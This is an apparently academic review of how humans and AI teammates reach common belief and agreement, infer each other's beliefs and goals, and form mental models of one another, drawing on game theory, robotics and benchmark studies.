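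Establishing common p-belief doesn't require checking infinitely many levels of belief about other people's beliefs. *Common p-Belief* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) gives Monderer and Samet's shortcut, which uses p-evident events. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. If everyone also believes some fact with probability at least p whenever the event happens, then the fact is common p-belief whenever the event happens.

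In the storeroom with one unacknowledged message, "the message arrived" is such an event. When it happens, the person is certain of it and the AI believes it with probability q. Both also know that the AI's signal pointed right, so that fact is common q-belief. Morris and Shin show that with endless confirmations, the enemy's unpreparedness is never common p-belief for any p of one half or more, however many messages arrive, because one side always thinks it more likely than not that its last confirmation didn't reach the other.

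Common p-belief is enough for many purposes. Suppose a game has finitely many players and actions, and each player would strictly lose by departing from some plan when the payoffs are common knowledge. The plan still works if the payoffs are only common p-belief, for some p below 1. Morris and Shin argue that partners who reliably follow a rule chosen for the whole team don't even need common p-belief, only a channel that usually works.

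The approximation can fail when the players choose from a continuous range. Morris and Shin imagine the generals in peacetime, trying to meet on a long street. Both prefer the open-air bar at one end in dry weather and the restaurant at the other end in wet weather. One sees the weather, while the other has a slightly unreliable forecast. Each is rewarded for standing close to the other, and also when the other is at the preferred end. Neither gains directly from moving to that end himself, so each moves slightly towards where the other might be if the forecast were wrong. Each then adjusts to the other's move, and this continues until both choose the same spot in all weathers, however good the forecast is.

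The problem again arises because the generals have separate interests. If they followed a rule that maximized the sum of their payoffs, each could go to the end that the weather or the forecast indicates. With a forecast that is wrong 5% of the time, they would earn a combined average of 0.85, compared with 0 if they ignored the weather.

### Common knowledge without simultaneity

The nanosecond example suggests that the usual definition of common knowledge is also too strict about timing. It requires everyone to reach common knowledge at the same instant, which is more than most coordination needs. Gonczarowski and Moses (2024) point out in *Common Knowledge, Regained* that, under this definition, nothing said in a video meeting becomes common knowledge, because the network delay varies slightly. Yet the participants can safely act as if what was said were common knowledge.

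Gonczarowski and Moses instead tie each person's knowledge to an event they observe. A message's contents can be common knowledge between Alice when she sends it and Bob when he receives it. When Alice sends the message, she knows that Bob will know, when he receives it, that she knew its contents when she sent it, and so on. Sending and receiving can be hours apart, as long as neither ever happens without the other.

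Gonczarowski and Moses apply the new definition to two generals who want to attack at sundown and need an hour to prepare. Around noon, one learns that conditions are good and sends an emissary, who will certainly arrive one to two hours later. Neither general has an accurate clock. The news does not become common knowledge before sundown under the old definition, but it does under the new one, and both can prepare in time. For a large family of such problems in which any failure carries an infinite penalty, Gonczarowski and Moses prove that the generals can attack in equilibrium exactly when they have common knowledge, in the new sense, that conditions are good and that there is time to prepare.

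The new definition handles delayed messages but not lost ones. If the AI's message in the storeroom might never arrive, the AI can't know just from sending it that the person knows what it says. Gonczarowski and Moses note that their definition doesn't resolve the problem in Rubinstein's game either. When failures carry a finite penalty, they replace common knowledge with common p-belief, which they tie to events in the same way.

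### Agreeing on an estimate

Besides knowing whether a message arrived, the partners may need to agree on a number, such as the probability that the part is on the left. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two people cannot "agree to disagree", meaning that if they share a prior and their current estimates are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be the same.

In the earlier case, the person's signal points left and the AI's points right, so the person gives the left room a probability of 0.8 and the AI gives it 0.2. If they tell each other these numbers, each can work out the other's signal, and both revise their probability to 0.5.

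A shared prior means that before receiving any private information, the person and the AI assign the same probability to every combination of the part's location and the two signals. This is a strong assumption for a person and a machine. Suppose the person thinks the AI's signal is right 80% of the time, but the AI's software uses 95%. After they exchange signals, the person gives the left room a probability of 0.5 and the AI gives it about 0.17. They disagree despite having the same evidence because they assume different accuracies for the AI's signal.

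Aumann's theorem does not cover how long the partners must talk. In 2005 Scott Aaronson proved an upper bound of order 1/(δε²) on the number of messages that two agents with a shared prior need to bring their estimates within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ. For estimates within 0.1 of each other and a 5% chance of failure, that is 2,000 messages, times a constant. The bound does not depend on how many states the world might be in.

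### Agreement without a shared prior

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) extends this work to people and AI systems that start from different priors. Its model has N agents and M tasks. Each task has at most D possible states and an objective that gives every state a score between 0 and 1. The agents agree on a task if, with probability greater than 1 − δ, their expected scores differ by no more than ε.

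Nayebi proves that ideal reasoners need at most on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. For one person, one AI and one task, the bound is on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²).

The first term is needed because the agents start without a shared prior. It covers the stage in which they exchange their expected scores until their beliefs are compatible with some common prior. While they disagree, at least one agent soon receives a surprising message and can distinguish states it could not distinguish before. This can happen to each agent at most D − 1 times. The second term covers the rest of the conversation, which proceeds as in Aaronson's work. It has δ² where Aaronson's two-agent bound has δ because Nayebi builds on Aaronson's result for larger groups.

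D can be very large. A task described by twenty yes-or-no facts has 1,048,576 states. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the second term is 40,000, so the first term dominates. The bound keeps the same order with coarser messages, such as when the agents report only whether their estimate is high, medium or low.

These are upper bounds, and Nayebi also proves lower ones. For some choice of objectives and priors, any method of communication needs at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, and recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives. The recommendation is sensible, but the bound grows only in proportion to the number of tasks. For two agents, a hundred tasks and ε = 0.01, it is a constant times about 2,700 bits, and 2,700 bits is less than a page of text. The bound grows exponentially only if the number of separate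 objectives does, for example with one objective for every state.

The lower bound is also a worst case. Even perfect reasoners need a lot of communication to agree on some sets of objectives, so better AI models will not remove that need. The bound does not show that an ordinary team's objectives are like this, and objectives that overlap may need far less discussion. Nayebi proves a lower bound that grows with D only for a narrower class of methods, in which the agents first construct a shared prior in a particular way and no single bit changes anyone's beliefs much.

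For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi's upper bound on the number of steps to agreement grows exponentially in D. In one example with two agents, a single task and very loose tolerances, the bound exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. A bound that large is useless in practice, but it applies to only one procedure, and two such agents might still agree quickly in some other way.

A more serious difficulty for human-AI teams is that Nayebi's ideal agents know which states the others can tell apart. The cook would have to know exactly what the robot's camera can distinguish, and the robot would have to know what the cook could have heard over the extractor fan. The two lacked much of this knowledge to begin with. Nayebi's agents with limited computing power need somewhat less, but each must still be able to sample from the others' priors.

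### Agreement on the next decision

Closeness of estimates is also an imperfect guide to what a team needs. Suppose each partner goes to the room they think is more likely to hold the part. If the person gives the right-hand room a probability of 0.75 and the AI gives it 0.95, they fail to agree within 0.1 but go to the same place. If they instead give it 0.49 and 0.51, they agree to within 0.02 but go to different rooms and lose 10. Nayebi's framework can handle this because the objective can be whether a given action is best, and he notes that agreement on full expectations is not always necessary.

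Agreeing on an action does not make it a good one, however. Suppose the person and the AI each see a different lamp, equally likely to be on or off, and the part is in the left room only if the lamps match. Each gives the left room a probability of 0.5. They agree, but exchanging these estimates would teach them nothing, no matter how often they did it. If they always go left, they earn 5 on average. If the AI reports its lamp and the person replies with the name of the room, they earn 10 using two bits of communication.

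Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, prove that in some problems the agents agree at once on which action is best, yet earn a small fraction of what they would have earned after a short, well-chosen exchange. If they keep talking until their choice can no longer change, they may need exponentially more bits than they would need to reveal everything they saw.

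Bedaywi and colleagues therefore ask how few bits a team must exchange to choose an action with a given expected reward. If a short exchange is enough, their algorithm finds another with almost the same expected reward, in time polynomial in the number of observations and actions. The number of bits in the exchange it finds grows exponentially with the length of the shortest one, but does not depend on the number of possible observations. So a doctor and a diagnostic system with thousands of possible findings between them may need only a brief conversation if a few distinctions are enough to choose the treatment.

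Their model ends with one action, but in a longer task the distinctions that matter keep changing. The cook and the robot can safely disagree about when the dishwasher will finish while there are still clean plates on the rack. Once the robot takes the last one, the disagreement matters because the cook has to decide whether to wait or wash a plate by hand. To bring it up in time, the robot needs some idea of when the cook expects the dishwasher to finish.

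## How an AI infers what its human partner believes

An AI can estimate a person's beliefs from what the person could have seen and from what the person then does. If the cook was facing the chopping board when the dishwasher started, the robot can guess that the cook doesn't know when it will finish. If the cook later tries to take out a plate mid-cycle, the robot has stronger evidence of this.

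### Filtering the AI's map through the person's view

Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, built a household robot that uses the first kind of evidence. The robot keeps one map for its own beliefs and another for its estimate of the person's. Each map lists objects with their types and locations, and both start as copies of a map made when nothing was out of place.

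The robot updates its own map with a camera that also measures depth. It matches the objects it sees to remembered objects of the same type, choosing the pairing with the smallest total distance. It therefore treats a mug on the sofa as the one that used to be on the shelf, rather than as a new mug.

To update the person's map, the robot first estimates where the person is and which way they are facing. It judges their direction from the line of their shoulders and hips, because head direction is hard to see from across a room. It then assumes that the person has seen every object in its own map that is within their field of view and not behind a wall. If the robot loses sight of the person and finds them somewhere else, it guesses their path with A*, a standard route-planning algorithm, and adds what they would have seen on the way.

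Kolb and colleagues measure the difference between two maps with a quantity they call SMCC, for "summed minimum cost by class":

SMCC(A, B) = Σ_c minCost(A_c, B_c)

For each class c, such as cups, minCost is the smallest total distance the objects would have to move for their locations in map A to match those in map B. Suppose the robot infers that the person remembers cups at 0 and 3 metres along a counter, but the person remembers them at 1 and 3 metres. The SMCC is 1 metre, or 0.5 metres per object. Cups are interchangeable here, so tracking a specific one, such as the blue cup, requires a separate class for it.

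The main test took place in a simulated house. A person left it tidy, and while they were out, their children held a party that left most of the objects in different places. The person then returned and walked through the rooms for about a minute, followed by the robot. The robot's estimate of where the person believed each object to be was wrong by an average of 0.356 metres, much less than the person's own error about where the objects were. The person still had some false beliefs after the walk, which the robot could find and use to point out misplaced objects.

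Giving the robot perfect object detection, the person's exact pose or their true path made little difference, and the average error stayed between 0.34 and 0.38 metres in every combination. Leaving out the guessed path did no harm either, probably because the robot was following the person and rarely lost sight of them. The robot's error about the house was more than a third as large as its error about the person's beliefs. Kolb and colleagues attribute the error about the house to the simulator, which does not report exactly where the cameras are. Mistakes in the robot's map of the house pass into its map of the person's beliefs, because the second map takes its contents from the first.

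*Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* (Kolb and Feigh, 2024) gives an example from a cooking video game. A player put a plate down on a counter outside the robot's view. The robot's own map still showed the player holding the plate, so its estimate of the player's beliefs did too. The filter works well when the robot knows something the person has missed, but when the person knows more, the filter attributes the robot's mistake to the person.

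The simulated person in the party test also noticed everything in view and remembered it using the same matching method as the robot. Real people notice and remember less. Kolb and Feigh had 30 people play the cooking game online, pausing it every 30 seconds to ask questions such as where the nearest tomato was. Even when the robot could see the whole kitchen, its predictions of their answers scored only 55% to 75% on average. Restricting its view did not lower the score significantly.

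The robot would have predicted the players' answers almost exactly as well by assuming they were always correct. Players soon saw most of the changes in the small kitchen, so a filter based on visibility could find few false beliefs. Their mistakes came mainly from failing to notice, understand or remember things, which the filter did not model.

An AI cannot tell how a person interprets something just from knowing that they can see it. Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2021), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, studied teams of three people searching a collapsed building in the game Minecraft. Players could leave numbered markers outside rooms. Two players learned from their instructions that marker 1 meant "no victim here" and marker 2 meant "regular victims here", but the third was given the opposite meanings. Players who saw the same marker could therefore form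 different beliefs about the room.

The researchers' system tried to infer which player's instructions reversed the marker meanings from what each player could see and which markers they placed. For example, a player who places marker 1 just after seeing a victim probably has the reversed meanings. The system was right in 65% of 52 missions, compared with 33% for guessing. On another 12 missions, it scored 41% and human observers scored 33%, a difference of one mission. It did worst with players who rarely used markers or made up their own meaning for them, such as rubble that needed clearing.

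### Working backwards from actions

The second route, Bayesian inverse planning, starts with a model of how a person with a given goal and given beliefs would act. The AI then uses Bayes' rule to find the combinations of goal and belief that best explain what the person did. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives this formula for the probability of a goal g and a series of beliefs b, given the actions a:

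P(g, b₀:T | a₁:T) ∝ Σₛ P(g) P(s₀) P(b₀ | s₀) × Πₜ P(aₜ | bₜ₋₁, g) P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ) P(bₜ | sₜ)

The first three probabilities describe what the AI expects before the person moves. Then, for each step, the formula multiplies the probabilities that someone with that belief and goal would take the action, that the action would change the world as supposed, and that the person would form the next belief. The sum covers every state the world might have been in, since the AI may not know the actual one.

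People don't always take the best action, so these models usually treat better actions as more likely but not certain. In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024), the probability of an action is proportional to exp(−βQ). Q is the estimated effort needed to reach the goal after that action, averaged over the states the person considers possible, and β sets how consistently the person picks actions with lower Q. If β = 1 and effort is measured in steps, a person who thinks one route takes 3 steps and another takes 5 is about 7.4 times as likely to take the shorter one.

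Ying and colleagues compared their model's inferences with those of people watching a character search a maze for keys hidden in boxes. Later actions can reveal earlier beliefs. When the character goes straight to box 3, an observer can infer that it expected a key there from the start. If box 3 is empty and the character then walks past box 2 to box 1, it probably now considers box 1 more likely than box 2 to hold a key. The model's judgements of statements about the character's beliefs correlated highly with people's.

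The same reasoning can reveal a wish the person never fulfils. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) revisits a 2017 example from Baker and colleagues, in which a student choosing between food trucks can't see what is parked behind a wall. The student goes round the wall, finds a Lebanese truck and turns back. The best explanation is that they were hoping for the Mexican truck, which isn't there that day.

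People can also be wrong about how the world works. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, suggest that actions which look like poor choices may be close to the best ones under the person's own model of what those actions do. A driver who skids on ice may have braked correctly for a dry road. In their method, the probability that a person in state s takes action a is

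π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) ÷ Σₐ′ exp(Q(s, a′)),

where Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] and V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)). Q is now a value and not a cost, so higher is better. It adds the immediate reward R to the discounted value V of the next state s′. The expectation uses the next states that the person expects, which may not be the ones that really follow. The method searches for the expectations that make the observed actions most likely.

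Reddy and colleagues tested this on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. Using the method, the researchers found that the players' actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. Software then estimated where each player expected to go next and chose the thruster that would take them there. With this help, players landed between the flags significantly more often and crashed less. When asked whether the game carried out their intended actions, they gave an average rating of 5.25 out of 7 with the help and 2.75 without it. The researchers could not check the inferred beliefs directly, but badly wrong ones probably would not have helped this much.

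### A stale belief or a different goal

Suppose a person walks into the kitchen wanting either a cup, with probability 0.7, or a plate, with probability 0.3. Both used to be in the cupboard, but the robot has moved the cup to the table. There is a 0.6 chance that the person didn't notice, whichever item they want. The person then walks to the cupboard. If people always go where they think the item is, the possibilities are:

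| Wants | Noticed the move? | Probability before the walk | Would go to the cupboard? | Probability after the walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | No | 0.42 | Yes | 0.58 |
| Cup | Yes | 0.28 | No | 0 |
| Plate | No | 0.18 | Yes | 0.25 |
| Plate | Yes | 0.12 | Yes | 0.17 |

The walk rules out the second row. The other three rows add up to 0.72, and dividing each by 0.72 gives the last column. The cup is still the person's more likely goal, with probability 0.58. The chance that they missed the move has risen from 0.6 to 0.83, so the AI has learned something about both the person's goal and their belief.

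An AI that assumes the person knows where everything is would conclude that they want a plate, because nobody who knew about the move would look for the cup in the cupboard. This assumption is common. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* simplifies the formula above by assuming that the person being watched knows the full state of the world.

Allowing for occasional random mistakes does not solve the problem. If the AI assumes that a fully informed person goes to the wrong place 5% of the time, it gives the cup a probability of only 0.11. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) warn that treating systematic errors as random noise can lead to wrong conclusions about what people want, and they recommend inferring beliefs, biases and preferences together.

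Even an AI that does this can't tell the remaining explanations apart by studying the walk. Someone who wants the cup and didn't see it being moved would walk to the cupboard in the same way as someone who wants a plate. Every step is equally likely under both explanations, so the odds between them stay at 0.42 to 0.30, the same as before the person started walking.

Evans and colleagues describe a similar case, in which someone takes a long route to a vegetarian cafe. The person may have been avoiding a doughnut shop that would tempt them, or may have hoped to eat at a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The detour is evidence that they like noodles only if they thought the noodle shop was open.

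The problem is harder in general, because a person who wants the cup and plans well behaves exactly like one who wants to avoid it but always does the opposite of what would achieve this. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that preferring simple explanations does not settle such cases. An AI therefore has to assume something about how people's beliefs and goals lead to actions. In the cup example, the assumption was that people go where they think the item is.

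People may break even this rule. Someone who saw the robot move the cup might still walk to the cupboard out of habit. If they do so 20% of the time, the probability that they want the cup rises slightly, to 0.61, but this includes a 0.07 probability that they know where it is and went to the cupboard by mistake. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that allows for such slips, short-sighted plans and muddled goals. In one of its puzzles, a character uses up a key that it needed to reach a red gem. Both human observers and the model still inferred that the character wanted the red gem. A standard model, which allows only for random noise in the character's choices, shifted towards inferring that it wanted a yellow gem it could still reach.

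The AI can get further evidence by waiting until the person opens the cupboard. Someone who wanted a plate will take one, and someone who wanted the cup will start looking elsewhere. But by then, the person who wanted the cup has made a wasted trip.

The AI can also estimate more carefully what the person saw, using the filter from the first route. If the person had their back turned and the AI puts the chance that they missed the move at 0.9, the probability that they want the cup becomes 0.68. If they were looking straight at the robot and the chance that they missed the move is 0.1, the probability that they want the cup falls to 0.19. The cup is the more likely goal whenever the chance that they missed the move is above 0.43.

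What a person says is also evidence of their goal. If the person says "I'll put the kettle on", and someone who wants a cup is three times as likely to say this as someone who wants a plate, the probability that they want a cup rises from 0.58 to 0.81. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) combines people's actions and instructions in this way. It also warns that an assistant should not treat its own actions as evidence about the person's goal. For example, a robot that has started to fetch a plate should not take this as a sign that the person wants one.

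An AI can also learn about a person's beliefs when it already knows their goal. For example, if someone asks where the cups are kept and then goes to the cupboard, the AI knows they are looking for a cup. Reddy and colleagues used tasks with known rewards to learn how people think a game works. They found that one task is not enough, because a belief that every action leads to the target could explain any behavior. Using several different tasks rules out such explanations. In their simulations, a method for learning rewards and beliefs at the same time did much worse.

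These methods are harder to use when the person is still learning, because the beliefs the AI has inferred may go out of date and the person's early actions may be a poor guide to what they want. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem mathematically for people whose choices improve over time. They prove that an observer can reliably learn the person's preferences under some assumptions about how the person learns, and that no such guarantee is possible under others.

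### When the person is also modelling the AI

The person may also have beliefs about the robot itself. A person who expects the robot to mention anything it moves will take its silence as a sign that the cup is still in the cupboard. To predict this, the robot needs a model of what the person expects it to do.

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) introduced the interactive POMDP, in which an agent holds beliefs about both the state of the world and the possible models of the other agent, including what that agent believes, wants and can observe. Unlike a Dec-POMDP, an interactive POMDP describes the problem from one agent's point of view, and that agent's reward may differ from the other's.

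After each step, the agent uses each candidate model of its partner to predict what the partner would have done. It gives more weight to the models whose predictions fit what it has just observed. Then it works out what the partner might have observed and updates the beliefs in each model accordingly.

A person's beliefs may include beliefs about the robot, so the models can nest without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out that agents with infinitely nested beliefs are not computable, so they define finite levels of nesting. At level 0, the robot has beliefs only about the world and treats the person's actions as noise. At level 1, it also has beliefs about a level-0 person, such as someone who thinks the cup is in the cupboard. At level 2, it models a person who is modelling the robot, which it must do to predict how that person will interpret its silence.

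If the agent considers M models at each level, solving the problem at level l requires solving on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about 10 at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. Each can be hard to solve on its own. The amount of computation also rises steeply with the number of agents. *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015) describes an earlier method that could find good plans for one agent among four others when the problem had no special structure to exploit.

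Nested reasoning takes much less computation when all agents can observe the full state. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) studies this case, and the computation its planner needs grows only linearly with the number of reasoning levels. Since no agent has private observations, the other agent's choice depends only on the visible state, and the planner can work it out once for each state at each level. Under partial observability, the planner has to consider every belief the other agent might hold in the same state.

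*Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (Jha, Le and colleagues, 2023) reduced the computation needed by training a neural network to suggest which possibilities to consider. In one of the paper's simulated games, Alice wants to put two of ten blocks together, and Bob either helps or hinders her without knowing which two. To tell which Bob is doing, an observer must work out what Bob thinks Alice wants. Alice has 45 possible goals and Bob has two, which makes 90 combinations. With the network's suggestions, the observer was about as accurate using six hypotheses as it was checking all 90. The network's best guess about Alice's goal was right only about 17% of the time, but this was good enough because the planner then tested the network's suggestions against what Alice and Bob had done.

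The network reduces the computation needed for each level, but the total still multiplies with every level added, and these experiments stopped at level 2. Deeper models also need more assumptions that are hard to check. A robot may have good evidence about whether the person saw the cup move, but much less about what the person thinks the robot thinks they saw.

### Do language models use the beliefs they infer?

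A language model can often answer a question about what someone believes without any explicit planning model. Researchers call this ability literal theory of mind. Functional theory of mind is the ability to choose suitable actions based on such beliefs. A robot that can say "the cook thinks there is a plate on the rack", but never tells the cook that the rack is empty, has literal theory of mind but lacks functional theory of mind.

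*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same tasks to test whether AI agents can act on what their partners know and whether they can answer questions about it. Its 300 tasks are set in simulated homes, and most involve three agents. Each agent has private information, can enter only some rooms and can send only a few messages. To succeed, the agents have to work out who needs to know what. At the end, the researchers ask them about one another's knowledge, such as what state another agent thinks the fridge is in. The researchers included only tasks that agents could complete when everyone had full information, so failures should come mainly from coordination, not from trouble moving around or handling objects.

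Seven models took part, including Gemini-Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3. On the harder half of the benchmark, the models answered an average of 45.0% of the belief questions correctly, but none completed any task in all three attempts. Requiring three successes is a stricter standard than the one used for the questions, but even counting single attempts, the models completed about 5% of the tasks. Gemini-Pro answered the most questions correctly, at 63.3%, but completed only 6.7% of the tasks.

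On the standard half, by contrast, Gemini-Flash completed 42.5% of tasks but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly, and Gemini-Pro scored 39.2% and 27.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both. A model can therefore act well without being able to report what its partners know. The large gap on the harder half arose partly because Juneja and colleagues generated its tasks mostly from examples that current models had failed to complete, without also selecting for hard questions. The agents also answered the questions at the end, when they may have had more information than when they had to act.

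Juneja and colleagues examined 40 of the failures and judged that 37 were failures to coordinate over who knew what. In one, an agent knew which cabinet an object had to go in but told its partners only after they had put it in the wrong one. In another, an agent kept asking a partner to do something in a room the partner could not enter. All the partners were AI agents, so the results do not show how well the models would work with people, who can ask questions or notice that something is wrong.

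Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, ask how accurate an AI's inferences about its partner must be for acting on them to help. If acting on a correct belief gains 1 and acting on a wrong one loses L, acting is worthwhile when the probability of being right is above L ÷ (1 + L). In the cup example, an AI that is 58% sure should fetch the cup only if a wrong guess loses less than 1.4 times what a right one gains.

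One test uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. In this version, each of the four players interprets hints in one of two ways, and the others don't know which. Five language models read the first two rounds of 250 games and inferred how each player interpreted hints. The researchers then measured how teams acting on those inferences would score. Teams lose lives when they make mistakes, and they score zero if they lose them all. When observers made inference errors independently, acting on the inferences helped teams with five lives if the inferences were more than about 62% accurate, but teams with only one life needed about 85% accuracy.

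Accuracy alone was a poor guide to whether the inferences would help. In a separate task, a coordinator assigned jobs to twelve simulated workers with different hidden rules. Claude Sonnet 5.5 identified 50% of the rules correctly, well below the 66% to 78% needed to break even if mistakes were independent. Acting on its answers still helped because very few of its mistakes were the harmful kind.

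In Hanabi the opposite happened, because copies of the same model tended to make the same mistakes. GPT-5.4-mini misread players who had received at least one hint 32% of the time, compared with 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet the chance that three copies all misread the same player was 16% for GPT-5.4-mini and still 9% for Claude Opus 5.5. If their mistakes had been independent, those figures would have been 3.4% and 0.15%. A team of copies therefore had little protection when one of them misread a player, and in several cases acting on inferences that met the usual accuracy threshold lowered the team's score.

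More reasoning did not make Opus 5.5 more accurate about players who had received hints, even at its highest effort setting, where it used 13 times as many tokens per answer. Mixing four Claude models, including Opus 5.5, helped a little. The mixed team was less accurate on average than copies of Opus 5.5, but three different models all misread the same player 7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for three copies of Opus 5.5. If a robot asks three copies of one model whether the cook heard the last plate being taken from the rack, their agreement may add little to the first answer.

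## What people believe about the AI and how those beliefs go wrong

The cook also has beliefs about what the robot has noticed, what it can do and when it makes mistakes. If those beliefs are wrong, the cook could wait for help that isn't coming or redo a job the robot has already finished, even if the robot estimates the cook's beliefs perfectly.

### Four kinds of mismatch

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, in *Are you with me?*, sort the mismatches between teammates into four kinds, all of which could occur in the kitchen:

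- An omission is something one partner believes that is missing from the other's mental model. The robot has registered that its battery is nearly flat, and the cook has no idea.
- A false belief conflicts with established facts. The cook thinks the robot can wash dishes.
- An unsupported belief has nothing to confirm or contradict it. The cook thinks the robot works faster when the kitchen is quiet, but nobody has ever timed it.
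- A belief contradiction occurs when one partner believes something and the other believes the opposite. The cook thinks table six has had its soup, but the robot's record shows that it hasn't.

A single event can produce several of these problems. When the robot silently took the last plate, the cook lacked a fact that the robot had, and held a false belief about the rack that contradicted the robot's record. An observer could find the contradiction by comparing their beliefs, but would have to look at the rack to know which belief was wrong.

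Kowalyshyn and Scheutz counted these mismatches in twenty pairs of people playing a video game. Both players stood on the same tower. The Spotter had written descriptions of the targets but could not see far, while the Photographer had powerful binoculars but no descriptions. Each pair played four eight-minute levels. A language model labelled 1,447 mismatches in the transcripts, or more than two per minute of play. Individual pairs had between 44 and 176.

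Most of the mismatches were omissions. False and unsupported beliefs were rare, with seldom more than two of either in a level. Many pairs had fewer contradictions in the last level than in the first, but the number of omissions changed less.

Omissions were so common partly because the task gave each player only half of the information. The researchers also inferred an omission when a player's role implied that they should know something but their remarks did not reflect it. A Photographer who understood a description but said nothing could look like one who had missed it. Many omissions are also harmless. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz expect omissions to do the most harm when an action can't be undone, and contradictions to do the most harm when partners must act together at once, but they did not test this.

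Pairs with more mismatches in the first three levels tended to have more in the fourth, with a correlation of 0.56 between the average for the first three and the number in the fourth. The researchers warn that this may only mean that some pairs always have more mismatches than others. They compared mismatches with task success in just two pairs. The pair with fewer mismatches scored 8 out of 19 and the other scored 5, which is too little evidence to show that mismatches lower performance. *Teamwork doesn't just happen* (Grote and Kozlowski, 2023) provides better evidence that omissions matter. It reports a correlation of 0.42 between information sharing and team performance across many studies of human teams.

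### Measuring mental models

Transcripts show only the beliefs that come through in what people say. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* describes other ways to find out what people believe. Researchers can watch people work, interview them, give them a questionnaire, or analyse logs and eye movements. The most common approach in research on teams is to ask people to sort cards or draw a map of how the important concepts are connected.

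Each method has weaknesses. People don't always describe their own thinking accurately, and their behaviour depends on stress, fatigue and workload as well as on their beliefs. Researchers can learn only about what they think to ask. Asking may also change the answer, since a cook asked to rate how trustworthy the robot is may start to doubt it.

Researchers then have to turn the answers into a score, and different scoring methods can rank the same teams differently. Suppose two pairs of partners each answer ten yes-or-no questions about their kitchen. The first pair give identical answers and get six right. In the second pair, each partner gets eight right, but they miss different questions. The first pair's answers are 100% similar and 60% accurate, while the second pair's are 60% similar and 80% accurate. At least one partner in the second pair also gets each question right.

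A score can also account for each partner's role. If the cook's two mistakes are about charging the robot, and the robot's are about seasoning fish, both may know everything their own roles require. Testing each on the other's role would reveal the gaps. The review cites work by the psychologist Nancy Cooke, who found that team members often learn more about one another's roles over time, and that teams that do tend to perform better.

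Both the similarity and the accuracy of team members' mental models appear to matter. In Lim and Klein's field study of 71 military combat teams, teams performed better when their members had more similar models of the task and of the team. Teams with more accurate models also performed better, although some other studies found that accuracy had only a marginal effect.

### Does shared understanding improve performance?

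In *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (2010), DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus combined 231 correlations from 65 studies of team cognition. The term covers both shared mental models and transactive memory, in which members know different things and know who knows what. Team cognition had a strong positive relationship with performance, and it still helped to explain performance after they accounted for the team's motivation and how well its members planned and coordinated.

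These are correlations, and the influence probably runs both ways. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus note that people who work together repeatedly develop shared knowledge, which then guides how they work together.

It is less clear whether teammates should know the same things or different things. In the 2010 analysis, knowledge that members divided among themselves had the stronger link with performance. *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) repeated the analysis with newer studies and confirmed the overall link, but found a stronger one for similar knowledge. Only four of the 65 studies in the 2010 analysis had measured both kinds of knowledge, so it mostly compared different teams doing different tasks. *Conditioning team cognition*, a meta-analysis of 107 studies, finds that the strength of the link varies with the team's composition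 and circumstances.

It is not yet clear whether the same link exists in teams of people and AI systems. According to the 2022 review, shared mental models should help such teams, but inconsistent terms and a lack of good measures have held the research back. Many experiments on the subject never measure a mental model. One treated a shared display as equivalent to a shared model of the task.

Choosing what to compare the person's answers with is also hard, because a language model's stated beliefs may not match what guides its actions. On part of the EnactToM benchmark, for example, some models acted on their partners' knowledge better than they could report it. A similarity score based on such a model's answers would be a poor measure of how well a person could predict its behaviour.

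Several studies have asked only whether the person's model of the AI is good. Holstein and Satzger (2025) argue in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* that someone who takes advice from an AI needs to understand the subject, how the AI processes information, and what the person and the AI each do better. They note that most research treats these mental models as fixed, although they change as people use the system.

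### Knowing when the AI is wrong

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied how people learn when to accept an AI's advice. It defines the AI's error boundary as a function f that takes a case x and the AI's recommendation h(x), and returns "true" if the recommendation is correct and "false" otherwise. The person has a simpler function, m, which takes the features of the case they can see and returns "true" if they expect the AI to be right. If m matches f, the person knows exactly when to overrule the AI.

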